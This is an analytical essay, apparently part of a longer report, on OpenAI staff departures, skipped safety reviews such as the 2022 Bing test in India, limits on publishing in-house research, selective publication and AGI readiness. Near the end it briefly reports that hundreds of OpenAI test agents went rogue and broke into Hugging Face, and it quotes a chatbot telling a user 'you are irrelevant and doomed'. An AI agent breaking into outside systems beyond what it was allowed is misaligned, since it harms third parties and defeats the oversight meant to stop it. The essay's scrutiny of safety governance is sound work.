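The best evidence for the second premise came from the Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, found that the team got about 1 to 2 per cent. That figure may be a share of a larger total, since the company kept buying computing power after making the promise. But growth alone could reduce 20 per cent to 2 only if the total grew tenfold in the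 ten months before OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI could have intended to deliver most of the computing power in later years, though dissolving the team makes that hard to believe.

Someone could accept all this and still reject the third premise. The models of 2022 to 2024 could do limited damage, so perhaps OpenAI could move fast with them without much risk and still slow down for more dangerous ones.

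The driver in this comparison can see the school, but an AI company may not know which model has dangerous abilities until someone tests it. By then, the company needs to have trained staff and a habit of waiting for their results. Delay also becomes harder as customers and investors come to depend on the next release. But the danger becomes easier to see too, and governments and employees may push harder for caution. We can't tell from past conduct alone which pressure will grow faster.

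In a forum discussion of the Sutskever and Leike resignations, one commenter argued that OpenAI contained factions with different priorities, and that a company interested only in its image would not have published niche policy research. The commenter thought safety lost ground because of looming profits and the failed attempt to remove Altman, and that this wasn't inevitable. Another replied that if the faction in charge values safety mainly as publicity, the others' views hardly matter for predicting what the company will do. I find it plausible that both are partly right. If so, each safety-minded person who leaves makes the company a little more likely to act as the faction in charge wants.

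Kokotajlo described losing trust gradually, and a simple calculation shows how that can be reasonable without any single damning fact. Suppose an employee initially thinks OpenAI is equally likely to behave responsibly or irresponsibly near AGI. She then sees managers ignore a minor breach of a safety rule. She thinks a company that will turn out irresponsible ignores such breaches 80 per cent of the time, and one that will reform in time ignores them 50 per cent of the time, because the stakes are still low. Her confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly should fall from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent, and to about 20 per cent after three such incidents. It should fall less if all three had the same cause, such as one careless manager, because she would then learn little from the later ones.

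What counts as "responsible" also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AGI is. The Times reported that Kokotajlo put the probability of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent. At that level of risk, almost any company still building AGI looks reckless. A reader who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could accept every fact he gave and still consider OpenAI careful enough. That reader has more reason to care about cases in which OpenAI broke its own rules or promises, since those don't depend on an estimate of the risk.

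By September 2026 OpenAI was much closer to the period Kokotajlo had in mind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern" and raised serious unresolved safety questions about AI that helps to build more powerful successors. Two days later the company revealed that an even more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI deserves credit for raising the questions publicly, and perhaps for not releasing the model. But Kokotajlo had doubted that the company would slow down while such questions were open, and it had kept building.

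### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was about a safety rule that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had set for themselves. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks. According to Microsoft's account of its safety policies, they set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through this process.

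Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

At least one user in India complained at about that time. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta posted disturbing replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled replies other people received after Bing's public launch. The post does not show which model produced them. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature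 in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models".

When the Times asked about Kokotajlo's claims, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied them, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft reversed its position after the article appeared. In the updated version that JL reposted, Shaw says that Bing had run a "small flight", or limited trial, which mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

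Some copies of the story still mislead readers about this. The NZ Herald version includes only the denial, and Madhyamam, an Indian news site, places the reversal after the New Yorker investigation, although the investigation came out much later.

Microsoft's correction confirmed that the trial used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it first, but did not explain how the board responded. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider release. A late approval could have followed either a thorough review or a token one.

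It is also unclear how much OpenAI was to blame. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft broke the rule, and OpenAI's leaders are at fault mainly for what they did next. According to the same summary, OpenAI director Tasha McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, and former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton said that people had "kind of completely ignored" the incident.

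In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later cited the test as an example of OpenAI's leaders putting profit before safety. They relied on press reports, so their letter does not independently confirm the story.

Rosie Campbell gave a more measured assessment in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model itself had not posed a huge risk. She was more concerned about the precedent, because the company needed safety processes that it knew people were following reliably before the technology became more powerful. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

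Campbell's argument holds even if the test was harmless. A review is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so learning later that it was safe doesn't justify skipping the review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, applied the same principle to another case at the trial. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer supports the principle, but it isn't evidence that Altman did what the lawyers described.

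The only follow-up to the skipped review that Shaw mentioned was the late approval. A skipped review doesn't have to set a bad precedent, because a company that tightened its rules afterward might end up safer, much as airlines learn from near misses.

### Krueger's wider list of concerns

In the posts announcing her resignation, Krueger wrote that she had decided independently of Sutskever and Leike but shared their concerns. Leike had already complained publicly that OpenAI put products before safety and that his team struggled to get computing power. Sutskever had not made his concerns public, and his farewell post expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He also had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, according to a message from Kelsey Piper that thezvi quotes, so OpenAI's general release of former staff did not cover him. Krueger may have known more about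 his views than the public did.

Krueger then added her own concerns, which Business Insider listed. She wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement, and to take more care in using its own technology. She also wanted more done about effects on inequality, rights and the environment.

Much of this is easier to check than a forecast about AGI. An auditor with access could find out whether OpenAI records who approved a release, or what happens to someone who ignores a policy. Krueger did not mention the Bing test, but it shows why record-keeping and enforcement matter. Microsoft did not follow the companies' policy, and in 2024 its spokesman needed "more research" to establish which model Bing had been using in 2022.

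The phrase "lost confidence" describes Krueger less well than Kokotajlo. She wrote that OpenAI needed to do more, but she did not predict that it never would. Her resignation suggests that she doubted she could bring about those changes from inside the company, though this is an inference.

She also warned against treating these concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". Technology companies in general, she wrote, can weaken the people trying to hold them accountable by sowing division among them. Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, have often been at odds with those who fear losing control of future systems. Some in the first group think talk of extinction distracts from people who are already suffering, while some in the second think present harms are small by comparison. A company can take advantage of this by pointing to its work on catastrophic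 risk when it receives a complaint about discrimination, or the other way round. The two groups then argue about priorities instead of jointly demanding records they both need.

Both groups would have had reason to object to the Bing test. A user in India may have received abusive messages from an unreviewed model, and the missing review was a bad sign for how more powerful models would be handled. Enforcing the review would have helped with both problems.

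Critics can also be divided without a company's involvement. A team that spends a month testing a model for bias can't spend that month testing whether it helps people make weapons, and critics can honestly disagree about which matters more. Krueger gave no example of OpenAI sowing division. Her advice is most useful for demands such as better documentation, which help critics focused on either problem and take few resources from work on the other.

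### Whether the accusations were too thin

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter about the right to warn the public. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton asked why the charges felt "so thin". Kokotajlo had made one specific complaint, which Microsoft denied. Newton also thought signatories of such letters failed to connect their general worries to particular products and decisions, and said little about what safe development would look like in practice. But he sympathised with insiders who warn about problems before they happen, and thought they should be able to speak openly.

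Microsoft reversed its denial and Kokotajlo turned out to be right about the facts, which removed one objection to his account. But one small trial in India is still not much support for the charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI.

Newton suggested that confidentiality might explain the lack of detail. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who thought the letter was a serious mistake, wrote that staff had always been free to worry about AGI in public as long as they didn't share confidential information. His account supports Newton's explanation, because under that rule outsiders hear many worries but very little of the evidence behind them.

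A ban on criticism can't explain either case. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* records that Krueger was not subject to it either. Beth Barnes, who signed it when she left OpenAI, thought other pressures mattered more. In a post that thezvi quotes, she named confidentiality as one of the biggest. She added that AI companies can make life harder for a critic's former colleagues, and that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

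Confidentiality is a good reason not to hold the missing details against Kokotajlo and Krueger. But those details were not necessarily damning, because the same agreements would also have hidden trivial evidence. Confidentiality also does not answer Newton's complaint about what safe development would involve, since a former employee can describe a good safety policy without revealing secrets. Krueger listed the areas that needed work but not the measures she wanted.

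Evidence from other people helps more. Lawfare argued that the departures looked more serious alongside the old board's complaint that Altman was not candid about safety. McCauley similarly told the jury in Musk's lawsuit, in a recorded deposition, that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Her testimony makes Kokotajlo's story about the "pivot to safety" more believable, but it is not wholly independent because the directors had been hearing concerns from people inside the company.

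OpenAI's response to the Times also gave few specifics. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its safety record and that employees could use an anonymous hotline. No confidentiality agreement prevented OpenAI from publishing its own figures, and a breakdown of its spending on safety research since 2022 would have let readers check Kokotajlo's main complaint directly.

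## Limits on what in-house policy researchers may publish

Brundage gave a more specific reason for leaving OpenAI than Kokotajlo or Krueger had. He wanted to publish on subjects he found hard to publish on as an employee. He did not accuse the company of suppressing his findings, but in December 2025 WIRED reported a complaint closer to suppression from people familiar with OpenAI's economic research. Both complaints concern *publication review*, a company's procedure for approving, changing, delaying or refusing research its staff want to publish.

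A researcher at an AI company usually needs permission to publish, perhaps from lawyers, a security team and a press office as well as a manager, whereas a university professor can usually send a paper to a journal without asking anyone. Some of these reviewers' objections would persuade almost any outsider, while others protect only the company.

### Why a paper may not appear

Protecting trade secrets is the easiest limit to defend, but it becomes harder to defend when legislators need to know the secret. Brundage wrote in October 2024 that people inside the leading companies had realized that a model can improve by using more computing power when it answers, not only during training. Public analysis of what this meant for policy had only just begun. The European Union's AI Act used the amount of computing power spent on training to identify models that needed extra rules. Such a threshold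 can miss a smaller model that catches up by using more computing power on each answer. A policy researcher who knew this early would have wanted to warn EU legislators, but the warning would also have shown rivals what to investigate. Brundage does not say that OpenAI stopped anyone from giving such a warning.

Delay can be as harmful as refusal if people need the information by a certain date. An analysis of a bill is of little use a month after the vote. Google's handling of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is harder to judge, although it involved a safety document, not a policy paper. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company published a six-page model card, a short form of system card, three weeks after it opened a "preview" of the model to the public. The lawmakers said this broke a commitment Google had made at an international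 summit, while Google DeepMind stood by its practices. A report on a preview may be out of date by the time the model is finished, which is a fair reason to wait. But people were already using the preview, and they had no report during the weeks when it would have helped them most.

A company may also refuse or alter a paper because the finding embarrasses it. This is what people usually mean by censorship, and it can be difficult to tell apart from ordinary quality control. For example, an economist at an AI company might study 40 firms and find that those using chatbots hired 12 per cent fewer junior staff, and a reviewer might object that 40 firms are too few. The reviewer may well be right, and may sincerely believe that the sample is the only problem. The test is whether the same reviewer would have approved a 40-firm study in which junior hiring rose. Alteration is harder to detect,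 because moving a paper's most embarrassing number from the summary to an appendix does not make anything in the paper false.

Finally, researchers may avoid a topic because outsiders will read anything they write about it as company policy. OpenAI staff have published on delicate subjects. Hickey (2024), for example, gave his OpenAI affiliation on *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper about the military uses of general-purpose AI models. He argued that such models make it cheaper to turn civilian AI to military purposes, and so harder for one state to judge what another intends. But if he wrote a follow-up on whether OpenAI itself should sell to armed forces, journalists and foreign officials would take either answer as a hint of the company's plans, even with a disclaimer. A sensible researcher might choose another subject, in which case the company would never have to reject a draft and there would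 be none to leak.

### What Brundage said

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. He wrote that they were related and that each had played some part, but that it was hard to say which mattered most.

His first reason was that he wanted more time and more freedom to publish. He had no time for several subjects he considered important, and thought some of the work would have more effect if he did it outside the industry. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and so many people examined its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. His second reason was that he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, since he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do to prepare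 for more capable AI, and believed that from outside he could do more to help the world prepare.

Miles Brundage wrote that he had not always agreed with OpenAI's stance on publication review, but that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry. He had helped write several versions of the company's rules. He added that "for me the constraints have become too much". That is a complaint about whether the rules suited the work he wanted to do. He could have thought them right for a company of OpenAI's size and still no longer wanted to work under them.

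Other passages in the essay help show which limits bothered him. He expected to share findings at a speed "quite different from what's possible in industry", which suggests that delay was one of them. He also wanted to warn from outside OpenAI that policymakers needed to hurry, because people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from a company selling AI. The essay does not mention OpenAI blocking any paper or making him change any finding.

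Short reports of Brundage's departure tended to omit these qualifications. McKay, in *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*, wrote that Brundage had cited "growing constraints on publishing research". Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* summarised his motive as greater freedom to publish. Both are close to his words, but a reader who doesn't know that he helped write the rules, or that he thought some of them reasonable, could easily and wrongly conclude that he was accusing OpenAI of censorship.

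Brundage's essay still does not prove that OpenAI never blocked a paper. He thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for comments on earlier versions, and few people describe a quarrel frankly in a text they have shown to the other side. His confidentiality obligations may also have kept him from discussing particular drafts.

OpenAI's conduct when Brundage left suggests that relations were good. It offered his next organisation money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review the organisation's work before publication. OpenAI would have had little reason to give up that right if it had mainly wanted to control what he wrote. Brundage had not accepted the offer when he published the essay, because he worried that the support might make him less independent or appear to do so. An organisation that depends on a company for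 early access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company does not review its work.

### The paper Helen Toner co-wrote

About a year before Brundage left, Altman clashed with board member Helen Toner over a paper she had co-written. Unlike Brundage, Toner was not an OpenAI employee. She wrote the paper in her job at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), so OpenAI had no draft to approve. Altman objected after publication because of who had written it.

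*Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, came out in October 2023. It examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. A promise to be careful is weak evidence on its own because anyone can make one, so the paper looks at "costly signals", statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. For instance, a company that publicly commits to testing every model will be embarrassed if someone catches it skipping a test. Other signals cost money from the start, such as building a testing facility, or over many years, such as accounting for how a data centre uses its chips.

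OpenAI appears in the last of three case studies, after one on military AI and one on governments that promote "democratic AI". The authors report that researchers welcomed the system card for GPT-4. In their own view, however, it did less to show the wider world that OpenAI cared about safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, which the authors took as a sign that it was willing to give up an early lead to avoid starting a rush.

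The paper's criticism of OpenAI was fairly mild. It acknowledged that ChatGPT ran on a model already in wide use among OpenAI's customers, which probably explained why the company had not published similar safety tests for it. Its main criticism concerned the release's effect on competitors. Its praise of Anthropic for delaying a product is also open to question, since a company may have several reasons for a delay and outsiders see only the delay.

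Altman took Toner's paper more seriously. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) describes an email in which he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He considered the paper dangerous to the company, particularly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended it as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of those developing AI.

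Altman had a reasonable point about the weight of a director's words. An investigator or a rival's lawyer could quote Toner as an insider even though she had relied on public facts. A director who thinks a company is careless can also raise it in the boardroom, where she has a vote. Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman, also disapproved of the article. According to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), he testified that publishing it was "a strange thing for her to do" and that at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

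OpenAI had told the public that its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. That duty may sometimes require a director to say publicly that a rival did something better. She would also be a much less useful supervisor if the chief executive could have her removed for saying so.

Altman's actions after the reprimand are more disputed. In an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Tasha McCauley, also a director at the time, testified in May 2026 that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner to go, according to TechCrunch. McCauley knew firsthand what she had wanted, but she would have needed the other director to tell her what Altman had said.

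The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a similar account in The New Yorker, which cited an unnamed source. The New Yorker also cited someone familiar with Altman's view, who said he admitted being clumsy in trying to get a director removed but denied manipulating the board.

There is good evidence that Altman wanted Toner off the board after the paper appeared. The evidence that he lied in trying to remove her comes mainly from two directors who had voted to dismiss him, though their accounts agree. The 2026 trial did not settle what Altman had told directors about Toner. Musk's lawyer cross-examined Altman about his honesty, as DW reported, but Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a business. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed those claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

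The paper was also not the reason the board dismissed Altman. Toner said that directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal when the row broke out. Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had considered it for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. The row did make the dismissal more urgent. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, and if he had first replaced Toner with a supporter, the vote would have been tied.

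OpenAI staff could read about the dispute in the Times within days of Altman's return, so anyone deciding whether to write a mildly critical paper now knew how the chief executive had reacted to one by a director. Brundage doesn't mention the dispute in his essay, and no policy researcher who left in 2024 is known to have given it as a reason for leaving.

### The economic research team

OpenAI's economists moved in 2024 from Brundage's group to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Their work includes studying which jobs AI might replace, so it bears directly on whether people will accept the technology. It can also produce numbers that a company would rather not publicize. In 2023 Pamela Mishkin and three co-authors estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. OpenAI published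 this estimate, which was hardly reassuring even though it measured exposure and did not predict job losses.

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had since become "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. One was Tom Cunningham, who had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his staff page at METR, the nonprofit where he now works. He left OpenAI in September 2025, and in a farewell message to colleagues he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

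Other outlets made stronger claims than WIRED had. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* attributes the accusation to Cunningham himself, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* describes guardedness as self-censorship. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. The words from his internal message that WIRED's sources passed on describe a conflict between two jobs, but do not claim that OpenAI had silenced anyone. None of these reports identifies a study that the company blocked.

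The internal message is still fairly strong evidence that Cunningham was unhappy with the team's direction, because he wrote it for people who could have contradicted him. It is weaker evidence about publication review, because a research team can become an advocacy arm without a reviewer ever rejecting a paper if managers keep choosing convenient questions. For example, an economist could correctly measure how many hours ChatGPT saves teachers while nobody at the company asks how many translators have lost work.

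An OpenAI spokesman told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring a chief economist, and that the team's work covered possible disruption as well as benefits. Kwon had already replied to the concerns in a message to staff, which WIRED obtained. He did not think OpenAI should keep quiet about hard subjects, but he argued that people expected it to build solutions as well as point out problems because it was putting AI into the world, not only researching it.

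Kwon is right that a company has responsibilities a university department does not. If OpenAI learns that its product is about to put a lot of people out of work, publishing a paper is not enough. But if papers about problems have to wait for solutions, good news can be published at once, while a study of lost jobs might wait two years for a retraining programme to be designed. The published record could then become too optimistic even if nobody intends to hide anything. Kwon's message does not say that papers should wait, and it is consistent with publishing the problem first.

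### The rules at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The most detailed public account of publication review at an AI company concerns Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, they said tougher vetting had made it harder to publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that would help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad.

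Google DeepMind held some papers for six months and required researchers to get several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Berkowitz writes in *Shifting Tides* that the wait applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that other papers were never published.

The six-month wait has an understandable commercial reason. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. One current DeepMind researcher thought the company would be unlikely to release such a paper today. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported that the head of the start-up Iris.ai complained the new rules would slow innovation. She may be right, but Google has no legal obligation to publish research that its competitors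 could use to build products.

Holding back papers that make Gemini look bad is harder to justify, since a government buying an AI system would want to know its weaknesses. The Financial Times also heard that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. If two companies avoid publishing each other's weaknesses for fear of retaliation, the public may not learn about them. Someone close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

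DeepMind said in its defence that researchers now find out early which work they can publish, so they waste less effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Outsiders cannot learn anything about the papers it withholds from the number it releases. Early decisions may also make refusals less visible, because a scientist who learns in the first week that a project is unpublishable will probably drop it before there is a finished paper to block. Researchers who build their careers on publications may then leave, while those who care less about publishing remain at the company.

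Anthropic has explained its approach mainly for technical research. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it wrote that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. That rule applies to a subject regardless of the results, so it wouldn't justify withholding a study of jobs because its findings were unwelcome. Much less is public about how Anthropic handles its policy and economic papers than about how DeepMind does. Anthropic may be more permissive, or its staff may have talked less to reporters. OpenAI's rules are also hard to compare, because Brundage says he helped write them but doesn't describe them.

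### Whether accurate papers can mislead

Critics of in-house research sometimes argue that it misleads people even when every paper is correct, because the company chooses which papers to release.

Suppose a company's economists complete ten studies, each on how AI affects a different occupation. Five find bad effects, which the company does not welcome, and five have results it does. The company publishes all five welcome studies but only two of the unwelcome ones. A reader who trusts all seven will conclude that AI has bad effects in two of seven occupations (29 per cent), when the true figure is five of ten (50 per cent). Checking the published studies for errors would not reveal the discrepancy, because they contain none.

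Readers may also misjudge the size of the harm. Suppose the five unwelcome studies found job losses of 1, 2, 5, 8 and 12 per cent, an average of 5.6 per cent. If the company released only the two with the smallest losses, the average published loss for occupations that lost jobs would be 1.5 per cent.

Knowing that the company is selective allows only a partial correction. A reader who knew that it released 40 per cent of its unwelcome studies could divide two by 0.4 and recover the right number, five. Without that rate, the same seven papers fit very different realities:

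| Unwelcome studies completed | Unwelcome studies released | Share of released studies that are unwelcome | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 2 | 29% | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 29% | 80% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones. But the effect is well documented in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the complete set registered with the US regulator. In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials appeared to have been successful, but the regulator judged that 51 per cent of the full set had been. Drug companies or their researchers had left many disappointing trials unpublished and had written up others so that they seemed successful. Antidepressants still worked better than a placebo overall, but by less than it appeared from the journals.

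Selective publication matters most for the research that in-house staff are best placed to do, because outsiders may be unable to repeat it. Academics and campaigners may prefer alarming results, which bring them attention, and this might offset a preference for reassuring results at the companies, but only if both groups can study the same thing. Any economist can analyse official employment figures, so if one buries a result, another may find it. The records of what people type into ChatGPT belong to OpenAI, and an outsider cannot redo a study of them without the company's help.

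The company may also have withheld the three missing studies because their methods were poor. In that case, the record is better without them, provided the company held the five welcome studies to the same standard. Outsiders can't check this from the published papers, but the company could show it by letting someone independent read all ten.

When a company chooses which studies to publish, those with unwelcome results deserve more trust than those with welcome ones, because the company had a reason to hold them back and released them anyway. OpenAI does publish some unflattering results. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that, on a test about public figures, o3 made both more false claims and more accurate claims than the older o1 model.

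Part of the explanation may be that people expect a system card with each major model and notice when a familiar test disappears from it. Outsiders also compare cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Economic studies follow no such schedule. People who know that a company has studied translators and that it always releases good news can read its silence as bad news, but people who have never heard of the study can't infer anything from the silence.

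A company could fix much of this by announcing each study when it starts, as drug companies must now do for most clinical trials. In the example, readers would see that three of the ten announced studies had not been published, and could ask why. The company would reveal some of its research interests to competitors, and it could still give a good reason for withholding a paper. The list would still omit studies that researchers had decided not to propose, such as the economist's study of translators.

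## AGI readiness and the end of the team that worked on it

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on several questions that no product depended on. When OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, it divided up the staff and the projects. Some projects went to the Mission Alignment group, which OpenAI also disbanded in early 2026. Parts of the work have continued, but it is unclear who at OpenAI is now responsible for judging whether the company and the world are ready for what it is building.

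### The company's readiness and the world's

Brundage thought the term AGI encouraged people to imagine a single moment when everything changes. He therefore defined readiness as people's ability to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable" systems safely, securely and beneficially. These are three separate requirements. A company might train a fairly safe model, one that refuses to help anyone build a bomb, but secure it so badly that a foreign intelligence service could copy it. Another model might be both safe and secure and still put thousands of translators out of work with no plan for helping them, which is why economists belonged on a readiness team.

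Brundage considered OpenAI's readiness for AGI separately from the world's. OpenAI's readiness depends on things it controls, such as testing, security and how it decides to release a model. Other people mostly determine how ready the world is. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years, so the public would be exposed to risks from the others even if OpenAI were perfectly careful. He wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly, and wanted economists to work out what a tax on robots or computing power would do. He also worried that paid AI would become so much better than free AI that society would divide into "cognitive haves and have-nots".

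The world's readiness for AGI includes its ability to regulate OpenAI, so an OpenAI team that studies readiness is partly working out how governments should restrain its employer. Brundage had concluded that he could do that work better from outside the company.

### Not ready, but perhaps on track

In October 2024, Miles Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready when it mattered was a different question.

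Suppose a company needs ten safeguards before it can responsibly release a certain kind of model. It has four, so it is not ready today, but it adds two a year. If it will be able to build the model in three years, it is on track, because it will have all ten by then. If it will be able to build the model in two years, it will have only eight. Two people who agree about every safeguard can therefore disagree about whether the company is on track because they expect the model at different times. Someone who shared Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 had much more reason to worry than someone who expected it in 2050.

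In practice the number of safeguards is unknown, and researchers may find an eleventh. Brundage wrote that the answer depended on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how hard safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction. Campbell later testified that she had been concerned about the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement, because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The two may have had different people in mind, since Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, joined the board only in August 2024, nine months after the first replacements.

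Brundage wrote that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. He left open whether OpenAI would succeed, while Kokotajlo had already concluded that it would not.

Saying that a company is not ready for AGI is a fairly weak accusation if its leaders agree. But they still have to decide how fast to keep building, and their agreement makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them.

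### What the team worked on

Brundage wrote only that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do. Obsolete quotes a user on X who inferred that the executives weren't listening, since Brundage would surely have had more to tell them in future. That is possible, but he may also have left because it was now up to others to carry out his advice. Nobody has published the advice, so outsiders cannot compare it with what OpenAI did next.

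The team was also developing a framework of "levels of AI". Bloomberg had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI used an internal scale with five levels, and this was probably the framework Brundage meant. The levels are chatbots, systems that reason, agents that act on a user's behalf, AI that can help invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Such a scale would let a company set requirements for each level. A chatbot might need tests for harmful answers, while an agent that can spend money would also need a record of its actions and a reliable way to stop it. But a model may be an excellent agent in programming and a poor one in law, so a single level can overstate or understate the safeguards it needs. Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would publish a related paper.

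Campbell worked on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. To measure how much a model helps, testers might give it to one group of novices and give another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets in planning a biological attack. Policy researchers have to decide what result should stop a release and who should have the authority to stop it.

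She also worked on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, including Brundage, Campbell and Adler, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. Its recommendations included having people approve an agent's most consequential actions, monitoring the agent automatically, and ensuring that someone can always shut it down. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

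Brundage had told colleagues in his farewell message that "internal deployment", a company's own use of its AI, would become increasingly important. The break-in suggests he was right. His team might not have prevented it, however, because a team that recommends monitoring does not control whether engineers switch it on.

Campbell's subject furthest from OpenAI's business was digital sentience, or whether an AI system could have experiences, such as suffering, that matter morally. A company that runs millions of copies of a model could do a great deal of harm if it wrongly assumed the model had no such experiences. It could also waste money and restrict useful tools to protect a model that feels nothing. Customers rarely ask about this, so research on it depends on a manager who thinks it is worth funding.

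According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) coverage of Campbell's testimony, the team was particularly concerned about concentration of power, the possibility that a few companies might control a disproportionate share of AI capability. OpenAI would be one of those companies, so the subject was awkward for its staff but useful to its board.

### What "disbanded" meant

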